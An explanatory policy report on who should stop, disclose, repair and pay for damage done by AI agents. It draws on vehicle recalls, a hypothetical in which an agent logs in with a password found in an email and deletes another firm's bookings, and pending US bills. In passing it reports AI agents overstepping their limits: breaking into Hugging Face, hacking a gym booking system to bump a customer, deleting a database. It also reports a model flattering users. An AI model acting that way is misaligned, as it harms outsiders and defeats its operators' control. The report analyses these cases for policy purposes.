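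Cruise probably suffered worse consequences than the money it had to pay. Chapman (2024) reported in *NHTSA* that California revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver and that Cruise suspended driverless trips nationwide. Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software behaved after a crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

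#### Waymo's five recalls

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a much larger fleet of driverless taxis and filed five recalls in the year to November 2026.

| Recall filed | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Set off again while a school bus was still signalling traffic to stop | 3,067 | Software update, finished before filing |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Avoided roads likely to flood while Waymo worked on a final remedy |
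| June 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update on every car by 29 June |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Stayed off freeways, with no final remedy yet |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update, finished before filing |

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo taxi drove into floodwater on 20 April, and by the end of that day the company had restricted where its whole fleet could go in bad weather. NHTSA still told Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

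The construction zone recall took longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's own chronology. The first taxi drove past closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then made operational changes. On 18 May, seven taxis entered closed lanes near San Francisco, and Waymo imposed restrictions again. Its safety board decided to issue a recall on 8 June, 58 days after the first incident.

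Waymo reported that decision on 12 June, within the five working days allowed. Most of the delay came before that period began, which shows that the deadline by itself does little to limit delay. The restrictions in April and May probably protected the public more than an earlier report would have, though the events of 18 May suggest that Waymo relaxed the first restrictions too soon.

The software update also failed to end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips everywhere.

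Similar events followed Waymo's recall over illegal school bus passing. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company called the recall "voluntary" and promised to keep making fixes. Every affected car already had the new software by mid-November 2025. But most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after that, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026 the agency opened an investigation of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy had worked.

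Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Later updates may have helped. But a car gets a citation only if somebody sees the violation and the police act on it, so citation counts are a poor substitute for data from the cars themselves.

#### Tesla's two million cars

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because the controls on Autopilot, its driver assistance system, might not prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part.

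Tesla's remedy reached most cars quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 corrected cars (90%) by May 2024 and 2,007,492 (98.8%) by January 2026, which left 23,728 uncorrected after two years. Recalls that require a visit to a dealer often leave a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired.

Installing an update may not fix the defect. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the remedy after 20 further crashes. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also raises the problem that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In one test with the driver-monitoring camera obscured, NHTSA could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

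Tesla's recall of about 376,000 cars for a loss of power steering assistance went better. Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026, after Tesla corrected the fault remotely. A steering fault with a known cause is easier to fix than a system's poor judgement about road cones or a driver's inattention. Most agent failures in 2026 were also failures of judgement.

### What it would mean to recall a model

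A developer that hosts its own model can patch it, restore an earlier version or withdraw access. All three are faster than a physical recall, but they don't undo what an agent has already done.

#### Patching

A patch can retrain the model or change the software around it. Retraining may make the agent less likely to use passwords it finds in emails, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Blocking the agent from entering passwords at all is more reliable, as long as the block is outside the model and the agent can't get around it.

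Testing a retrained model often takes more runs than people expect. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. If Corvid runs 3,000 tests and sees no wrongful deletions, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent given 100,000 similar tasks a day would make about 100 wrongful deletions daily. Real tasks also differ from test tasks, as Waymo's repeated trouble with closed lanes suggests.

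Corvid should therefore restrict the agent first and then repair it, much as Waymo kept its taxis away from flooded roads. It could switch off the delete function for every customer within an hour and spend a month on the permanent fix.

A quiet patch would leave customers without notice. Waymo did not have to notify any owners about its recalls because it owned all the cars. That is reasonable for a taxi, since a crash is hard to overlook. But a Corvid customer may have lost records in March without noticing, and fixing the agent in June won't restore them. The notice needs to give the dates and the kind of damage so that customers know what to look for while they still have logs and backups.

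#### Rolling back and withdrawing access

Reverting to an earlier version works well when the fault is new. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, and began reversing it three days later. Its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

The earlier version may have faults of its own, including security holes that the update closed. Restoring it also won't help if every version has the same weakness. Waymo, for example, could not have fixed its construction zone problem by going back to the previous year's software.

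Withdrawing access to an agent stops every copy that the developer controls. It also disrupts customers, such as a pharmacy or haulage firm, that depend on the agent and have never had trouble with it. A developer can limit this disruption by disabling only the dangerous functions or, if the fault is not urgent, by giving customers time to switch.

American regulators have sometimes ordered withdrawals outside recall law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. The settlement concerned deception rather than safety, and the company still controlled the models. The commission couldn't have achieved the same result if outsiders had already copied them.

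#### Downloaded weights

A model's weights are ordinary files. Anyone who downloads them can alter them, pass them on, and keep them on a computer that never contacts the developer again. The developer can publish a better version, but it can't install that version on users' computers or switch off the old one there.

In March 2023, within about a week of Meta offering the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, which removed some of the easiest sources but could not delete copies on people's own machines.

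A website that hosts models could help by removing the faulty files, marking models built from them and contacting account holders who had downloaded them. Supermarkets similarly use loyalty cards to trace people who bought contaminated food. These measures work much less well once people have shared copies among themselves, and a person who wanted the dangerous version would ignore the message.

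Existing liability rules reflect this loss of control. Under section 10, a developer's duty to warn people depends partly on whether it can identify them, although it could still post a notice where they are likely to see it. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that releases weights commercially may be liable for a defect present at release, but not for an old copy that lacks an update if supplying the update was beyond the company's control. If another firm substantially retrains the model and sells an agent based on it, that firm counts as a manufacturer.

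Whoever runs the copy then has to do the practical work of a recall. If Hallam ran a downloaded model on its own computers, it would have to watch for warnings, test the replacement and shut down the old version itself. The developer's only good chance to prevent this kind of damage is before it releases the weights.

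## Proposals for who should repair the damage

AI agents will cause some damage whatever developers do before release. Politicians, law professors and campaigners have made several proposals for dealing with it, many of them since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most concern who would compensate Tarn Cold Storage, and few would require anyone to notify the company on Monday morning.

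None of the bills in Congress has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Five tests for dividing responsibility

People who write about accident law use five main tests to decide who should be responsible. They ask who controlled the danger, who could detect the damage soonest, who could prevent or repair it most cheaply, who profited, and who can pay. In the Tarn case, the tests point to different companies, partly because one company can do the repair while another pays for it.

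Hallam Freight chose the agent's permissions and can revoke them. Corvid can switch the agent off for every customer. Under a test based on control, each would therefore have to stop whatever it has the power to stop.

Tarn's staff saw the effects on Monday but couldn't tell that an agent had caused them. Hallam or Corvid could have known on Friday night if anyone had been watching the log. This is a reason to give the duty to notify to whoever holds the log.

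The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party that can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Suppose Corvid could spend £200,000, or £20 for each of its 10,000 customers, to stop its agents from using passwords they find in emails. If each customer had to set up its own block for £300, the total would be £3 million, so Corvid should correct this fault. But Tarn's staff know their own schedule and can rebuild it more cheaply than Corvid's engineers could, so Tarn should do that work and someone else should pay for it.

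Profit is a weaker guide because Corvid and Hallam both gain, Corvid from a subscription fee and Hallam from savings on staff. It is mainly a reason not to make Tarn, which gained nothing, bear the loss. If ability to pay were the only test, the richest company in the chain would have to pay even for a crime that a user had planned. Ability to pay works better as a fallback when the party at fault has no money.

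### Leaving it to existing law

The Trump administration prefers using the courts to apply existing liability law over writing new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Former White House AI czar David Sacks takes the same view. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, Eastland reports.

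Courts can act while Congress is still debating the issue. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies to improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

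Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he argues for stronger liability.

His warning fits some versions of the Tarn case better than others. If Hallam ignored an alert on Saturday, Tarn has an ordinary negligence argument, though the economic loss rule may defeat it. If Hallam and Corvid both took reasonable care, neither hacking law nor negligence law helps Tarn. Hawthorne raises the same problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, where he asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

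Bessent's formula also does not specify who the "creators" are when a customer configures the agent. According to The Fulcrum's summary, an earlier federal policy framework would not have held developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and it included a warning to Congress against open-ended liability. The two positions are compatible if a criminal misuses an agent, but it is unclear how they would apply to Dana, who gave an innocent instruction that the agent carried out in a harmful way.

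### Making developers pay

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

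That would help Tarn a great deal, because it would not have to find a careless decision inside a company it has never dealt with. A statute is probably the only way to introduce strict liability soon. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful.

Strict liability also makes deliberate ignorance less attractive, because a developer that has to pay whether or not it knew about a fault has more reason to find it early.

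Critics worry about the cost. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas has argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) disputes this. If one customer in 1,000 had an incident like Tarn's each year, and each incident cost £100,000, Corvid would pay for ten incidents a year among 10,000 customers, or £1 million. That is £100 per customer, on a subscription of £24,000.

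A developer with 100 customers faces the same average cost of £100 per customer a year, but it might pay nothing for nine years and then £100,000 at once. Frazier's concern is more convincing for that developer, though insurance could spread the cost. It is more convincing still if incidents are far more common or expensive than in this example.

The CLAIM Act mainly concerns compensation. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes its aim as making it easier for injured people to sue developers for damages. The Act would encourage Corvid to warn Tarn only if Corvid expected Tarn to trace the damage to Corvid.

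#### The hacking bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) explains in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the act would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

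The senators argue that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The bill is attractive mainly because it would close part of the gap in existing hacking law, which depends on someone's intent. However, its test of reasonable limits is close to negligence, so a careful developer could still avoid liability.

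Focusing on hacking would leave out much of the damage agents do. The false murder tip in Philadelphia went through a public web form, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working for PocketOS. Criminal penalties also would not repair the damage, since a fine normally goes to the government.

#### Model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written model bills for state legislatures. Its product liability bill (2026) treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless a third party alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, so Tarn could collect from whichever had money. The companies would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the damage. The bill would also void contracts that shift a frontier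 developer's liability onto other businesses.

The Future of Life Institute's other bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, as American law already does for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. It would not cover far smaller harm, such as a few hundred missing bookings. The bill bases this liability on ability to pay, finding that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure catastrophic harm.

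Some state bills would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk management practices, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed immunity for developers whose tools are used by licensed professionals, such as doctors and engineers, if the developers publish a model card and key design specifications, PYMNTS reports. The rationale is that a professional who knows a tool's limits can judge when to rely on it, which makes some sense for a surgeon but very little for Dana.

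### The AI LEAD Act and its conditions for deployers

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), lets a claimant sue a developer on four grounds:

- careless design
- a careless failure to give adequate instructions or warnings
- breach of an express promise about the product
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed

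On the last ground, the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care", and even to people who never bought anything from it. A claimant who challenges the design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. Tarn could point to a design that blocks the agent from using passwords it finds in emails.

A court could also infer a defect from the incident itself, if it was the kind that defects ordinarily cause. Similarly, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the software.

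#### When a deployer pays

A deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the product or causes the harm by intentionally misusing it. Hallam did neither. Connecting an inbox full of passwords was arguably careless, but it was not intentional misuse. If Corvid is solvent and before the court, the judge must dismiss the claim against Hallam under the Act.

Hallam could therefore escape the federal claim even if it had ignored Saturday's alert. State negligence law would probably still apply to Hallam, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. Without state negligence law, Hallam would have much less reason to stop the agent, even though it is the company best placed to do so.

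If Corvid is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, however, Hallam is liable in its place and to the same extent. Hallam can claim the money back from Corvid, but that right is worth little against a bankrupt company. If Hallam pays Tarn $100,000 and Corvid's creditors receive five cents in the dollar, Hallam recovers only $5,000.

The rule for shared fault is badly drafted. It makes each party "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally covers the whole loss, so if Hallam were insolvent, it is unclear whether Corvid would owe Tarn the full loss or only its own share.

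#### What the bill leaves out

The AI LEAD Act contains no duty to report an incident, tell a victim or restore data. A judge could issue an injunction, perhaps ordering Corvid to correct its agent, but that would come long after that weekend.

The claim for failure to warn has another gap, because the claimant must prove what the developer knew, or should have foreseen, when the product left its control. If Corvid first learns of the fault six months later, the claim doesn't clearly cover a failure to warn after that. Tarn might reply that an agent on Corvid's servers never leaves Corvid's control. That describes the technology fairly, but it is probably not what the drafters meant.

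Tarn may not be able to sue at all. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its enforcement section allows claims by attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Because the bill's definition of "person" lists corporations separately from individuals, a court might conclude that a company has no claim of its own. A short amendment would settle this.

Hallam might benefit more clearly if the agent had destroyed its own records. The bill makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability, so a court might not enforce Corvid's cap of one year's fees.

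The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supports the bill, arguing that consumers currently have no clear way to hold companies accountable. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Bexis (2025), on a blog about drug and device litigation, objects that the bill's findings seem to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. That is a reason to treat the findings with caution, but legislatures often act before courts have settled a question, and waiting for verdicts could take years.

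### Duties for companies that supply agents

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would open large online platforms to agents that act for consumers. In return, the agents and their suppliers would owe duties like a trustee's. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists duties to protect the user's data, follow the user's instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep real-time records that others can audit. Suppliers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove those that broke the rules.

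These duties mostly protect the user. The *AI AGENT Act* summary from Senator Mark Warner's office includes a "duty of loyalty", which would give Dana some protection against an agent that spent her money to please a seller. Tarn is not the user, and the duties that Davis Wright Tremaine lists don't include telling an outsider about damage. The firm also notes that the bill doesn't allocate losses when an agent exceeds its authority, such as by booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected.

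Still, the records could help after an incident. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a user's authorisation under the bill would be documented, limited in scope and revocable. Hallam could use the records to show what it had allowed the agent to do, and so could Tarn if it obtained them.

#### Bills that require a report

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to a duty to stop an agent. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI confirmed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers to have the technical capability to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Lieu's office says developers would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security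 and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights.

A shutdown switch is useful only if somebody decides to use it. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the alert of 27 June and chose to let the test continue, so the ability to stop the agents would not have been enough. Shutting down a whole model also cuts off every customer that depends on it. A better requirement might combine the switch with rules on who may use it and which alerts should lead to its use.

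The Great American AI Act, another discussion draft, would require large frontier developers to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, adds that these developers would have to publish plans for catastrophic risks and accept outside audits. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a voluntary reporting system.

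All of these reports would go to government. A regulator might pass a warning on to Tarn, as Services Australia eventually passed OpenAI's report to other agencies, but each extra step can add days. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence requiring whoever files a report to give the affected organisation the facts it needs at the same time.

### Judging the agent's conduct

Vicarious liability makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, and some scholars would extend it to AI agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that a court can apply this rule to an agent only if the agent had a legal duty that it could violate. Agents would not need property or rights to have duties, since the companies behind them would pay.

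Tarn would then have a simple case, because a reasonable assistant who found another company's password in an old email would not log in with it and delete things. Tarn could win without showing that anyone at Hallam or Corvid had been careless.

Ramakrishnan sees a "baseline problem" with artificial negligence. A court has to decide what to compare the agent with. If it chooses a careful person, an agent that makes fewer mistakes than people will still be liable for each one. If it chooses a typical agent, a dangerous habit that all agents share might count as reasonable. The human standard seems better for Tarn's case, because customers and neighbours already plan around what people may do.

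Yao takes a different approach with his Reasonable Agent Standard. He contrasts a model that drafts an email, which the user reads before sending, with an agent that runs on a schedule, remembers earlier sessions and sends messages itself. Such an agent creates a long and partly hidden chain of causes. Yao divides responsibility along that chain by considering control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and how far the agent departed from its task.

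In the Tarn case, Dana authorised the agent to tidy Hallam's schedule, and it departed from that task when it used Tarn's password. Hallam controlled access to the inbox, and Corvid controlled whether its agent would use passwords it found. This suggests liability for both companies and little or none for Dana. The result is sensible, but a court weighing five factors could easily reach a different one, and neither Hallam nor its insurer could predict the outcome with much confidence. The court would also need a log, which the companies Tarn is suing would hold.

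*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay, proposes that anyone who deploys a model be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent. Courts would treat OpenAI, for example, as though the company itself, rather than its AI, had hacked Hugging Face.

Responsibility is easy to assign in that example because OpenAI built, ran and tested the agents. The essay also favours putting full responsibility on the party most capable of preventing the harm. These two ideas conflict in the case of Hallam's agent because Hallam deployed it, but Corvid could have prevented the fault for every customer at £20 per customer.

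### Regulation before any damage

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent damage because they may have to pay for it later. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that liability has an important but secondary role as a "gap-filler" until lawmakers introduce proper regulation of frontier AI. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers create risks that fall on others.

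One argument for regulation is that a company can't pay more than it has. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a developer about as much reason to prevent an accident that would cost fifty times its assets as one that would cost only as much as its assets. Regulation can also cover the open release and internal use of models, which Ramakrishnan considers difficult cases for product liability. For example, a rule about testing agents on the open internet could have applied to the agent that entered the Medicare site.

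Regulators, however, have to know what to require. An agency that wrote detailed rules for agents in early 2026 might not have thought of visa applications or false police tips. Under liability, no one has to list the possible harms in advance, because the developer pays for whatever goes wrong and so has its own reasons to think ahead.

A regulator could make developers prepare for repair without predicting what an agent will do. It could require every developer to keep logs, name a contact who answers at weekends and practise shutting an agent down. These measures would not compensate Tarn, so even with a good regulator, compensation would have to come through the courts or from an insurer.

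### Insurance, compensation funds and agent identifiers

*The Stick the Carrot and the Net*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), sets out three broad approaches to harm by agents. The stick is tort liability, the carrot is immunity in exchange for safeguards, and the net is a scheme that compensates victims regardless of fault.

#### Compulsory insurance

Weil would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. An insurer that will have to pay has a reason to check an agent's permissions and to charge careless customers more. Insurance can't replace liability, though, because a company that will never have to pay for the damage its agent causes has little to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft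 Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance alone won't make companies bear the costs they create.

Britain's rules for self-driving cars show how insurance could also speed up repair. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, or from an owner who failed to install an update they knew was safety-critical.

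A similar rule would let Tarn collect from Hallam's insurer within weeks. The insurer and Corvid, which can both afford lawyers, would argue about the password later. Lawmakers would have to extend the rule to lost data and income, because the car scheme covers only injury and property damage.

Agents pose a serious difficulty for insurers because one fault could cause many losses at once. Car crashes mostly happen separately, but a bad update could make thousands of agents delete records on the same night. Insurers would probably limit what they pay for a single fault, so large losses would be only partly covered.

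Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for risks that nobody can insure. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and the developer and its insurer can pay at most $1 billion. The average harm is $100 million, but the average payment is only $1 million. If the same carelessness has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small incident first, punitive damages of $990 million in that case would supply the missing $99 million:

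0.1 × $990 million = 0.001 × ($100 billion − $1 billion)

The victim of the small incident would receive a very large windfall. American courts would also resist such an award, since the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. For a loss of $100,000, that suggests a limit of about $900,000 in punitive damages.

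#### A fund for agents nobody can trace

Insurance doesn't help if Tarn can't find out whose agent caused the damage. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hit by uninsured or untraceable drivers, and motor insurers pay for it through a levy. A fund for damage caused by agents could work the same way.

If 200,000 businesses used agents and one in 1,000 caused a £100,000 loss each year, the losses would total £20 million. If a compensation fund had to pay in a quarter of these cases, because the operator was bankrupt or nobody could find it, the fund would need £5 million a year, or £25 from each business. Under a flat levy, careful businesses would pay as much as careless ones, so a fund should supplement liability rather than replace it. The fund would also need ways to reject claims from companies that deleted their own data by mistake.

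#### Identifying the operator

An agent identifier works like a number plate. The software around the model attaches a digitally signed code to each request, and nobody can forge the signature without the operator's secret key. The website records the code, so after an incident the website's owner can ask a registry who was operating the agent.

Warner's bill would move in this direction by directing NIST to find or develop ways of verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the bill's list of suppliers as a way to establish human ownership. Of all these measures, identifiers would help Tarn most in the first few days, because Tarn could call Hallam instead of waiting for Hallam to call.

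But the bill assumes that agents will use a separate interface to access each platform. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act "as" the user. Hallam's agent similarly logged in with a customer's password, so it would have looked like an ordinary customer to Tarn's system. An identifier would have to come from software that the agent cannot switch off. It should also reveal the operator only after an incident, or websites could use it to track everything a person's agent does.

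### The Tarn incident under the main proposals

The table assumes that the relevant rule covers Hallam's agent and Tarn's loss. In every row, Tarn's own staff do most of the work to rebuild the schedule, so the column on restoring the data shows whether anyone else has to help.

| Proposal | Who stops the agent | Who notifies | Who must help restore the data | Who pays Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
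| Existing law | Hallam, under negligence law | Tarn tells its regulator and customers; Hallam's duty to tell Tarn is uncertain | Nobody, unless a court orders it | Hallam or Corvid, if careless |
| CLAIM Act draft | No new duty reported | No new duty reported | No new duty reported | Corvid, even if careful |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | No new duty reported | No new duty reported | No new duty reported | Corvid, if it set no reasonable limits on hacking; Hallam as operator |
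| AI LEAD Act | Nobody, unless a court orders it | Nobody new | Nobody, unless a court orders it | Corvid; Hallam if Corvid is insolvent or out of reach |
| AI AGENT Act | Hallam can revoke its authorisation | No listed duty to tell outsiders | No listed duty | Left to other law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Corvid must be able to | Corvid tells Homeland Security about certain incidents | Corvid preserves records, which may help | Left to other law |
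| No-fault liability for deployers | Hallam has a strong incentive | Nobody new | Nobody new | Hallam |
| Compulsory insurance that pays first | The policy could require Hallam to | The policy could require Hallam to | The insurer could send a specialist | Hallam's insurer, which then claims from whoever was at fault |

A combination of proposals would serve Tarn better than any single one. Corvid could be strictly liable for faults in the agent, and Hallam could be liable for its own carelessness, with Hallam's insurer paying first. Corvid and Hallam would also need a direct duty to tell Tarn what they know.

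### When the deployer is small

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether users, including small businesses with little technical expertise, should bear all these risks. Hallam can't inspect Corvid's model and could be ruined by a £100,000 claim. Lior thinks frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, though companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

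Hallam's small size is a good reason to move the cost of repairs to Corvid or an insurer, but Hallam should still have to tell Tarn, since a telephone call costs a haulage firm no more than it costs a multinational. Lawmakers could therefore exempt small deployers from formal reports and large payments while still requiring them to stop the agent and warn anyone it has harmed.

The AI LEAD Act protects small deployers well unless the developer goes out of business. A business that chose a cheap agent from a young company would then be liable for everything that company owed the victim. This may be fair to the victim, who had no say in the choice of agent, but many small firms would not realise they had taken on this risk.

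### When the model is open-weight

Suppose Corvid publishes a model, an anonymous programmer retrains it to be more persistent, and Hallam runs a downloaded copy of the retrained version on its own computers. Corvid can't monitor or stop Hallam's copy, so only Hallam can tell Tarn about any damage.

The proposals differ on who should pay. Under the AI LEAD Act, Corvid is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. The programmer counts as a developer, but if nobody can bring him to court, Hallam may be held liable in his place. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill releases Corvid only if the modification was both substantial and unforeseeable. Since people routinely retrain open models, Corvid would often remain liable.

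The institute's rule lets Tarn sue a richer defendant, but it could lead companies to stop publishing models that thousands of careful businesses use. A narrower rule might hold the publisher liable only for dangers it could have found by testing likely modifications before release.

In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) explains how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center use a comparison with medieval English law on animals to sort AI systems by their risk and by whether somebody can answer for them. A city's chatbot is like a pet dog, and a system that prioritises emergency patients is like a dangerous dog with an owner. Open models that thousands of people have copied are like foxes, which the law largely tolerated. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are like wolves, which people hunted down.

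The Hugging Face break-in, which Farrar presents as one version of the wolf scenario, fits the dangerous dog comparison better because the agents had an identifiable owner that could be made to pay. Hallam's downloaded agent isn't quite like a fox either, since Hallam is running it. The wild animal comparison works best for a worm that spreads by itself, where a compensation fund may be the only source of money and the victims have to repair the damage themselves.

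### When the user gave the instruction

Axios reports that a user in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. As far as the report shows, the user didn't ask it to hack the system.

Pearson (2026), in a student comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues for shielding end users from negligence claims because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. The argument is attractive in this user's case, since he could hardly have guessed how the agent would find him a place. A shield would also keep people from avoiding useful products for fear of liability.

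Under the AI LEAD Act, the man would count as a deployer, because the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summary defines the term to include people who use a product for themselves. He would not be liable unless he had intentionally misused the agent or substantially modified it. But if the developer went bankrupt, the rule that makes a deployer stand in for the developer could make him liable for its defective product, which seems harsh for someone who wanted a fitness class. Congress could limit that rule to businesses.

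A complete shield from liability would protect the user too much, so the shield should end when he learns what the agent has done. If the man saw the agent announce that it had removed another customer, he could have told the gym within a minute, and nobody else would have known so soon. He would not have to pay for a break-in he couldn't have predicted, but he would have to stop the agent, give up the place and tell the gym whose booking to restore.
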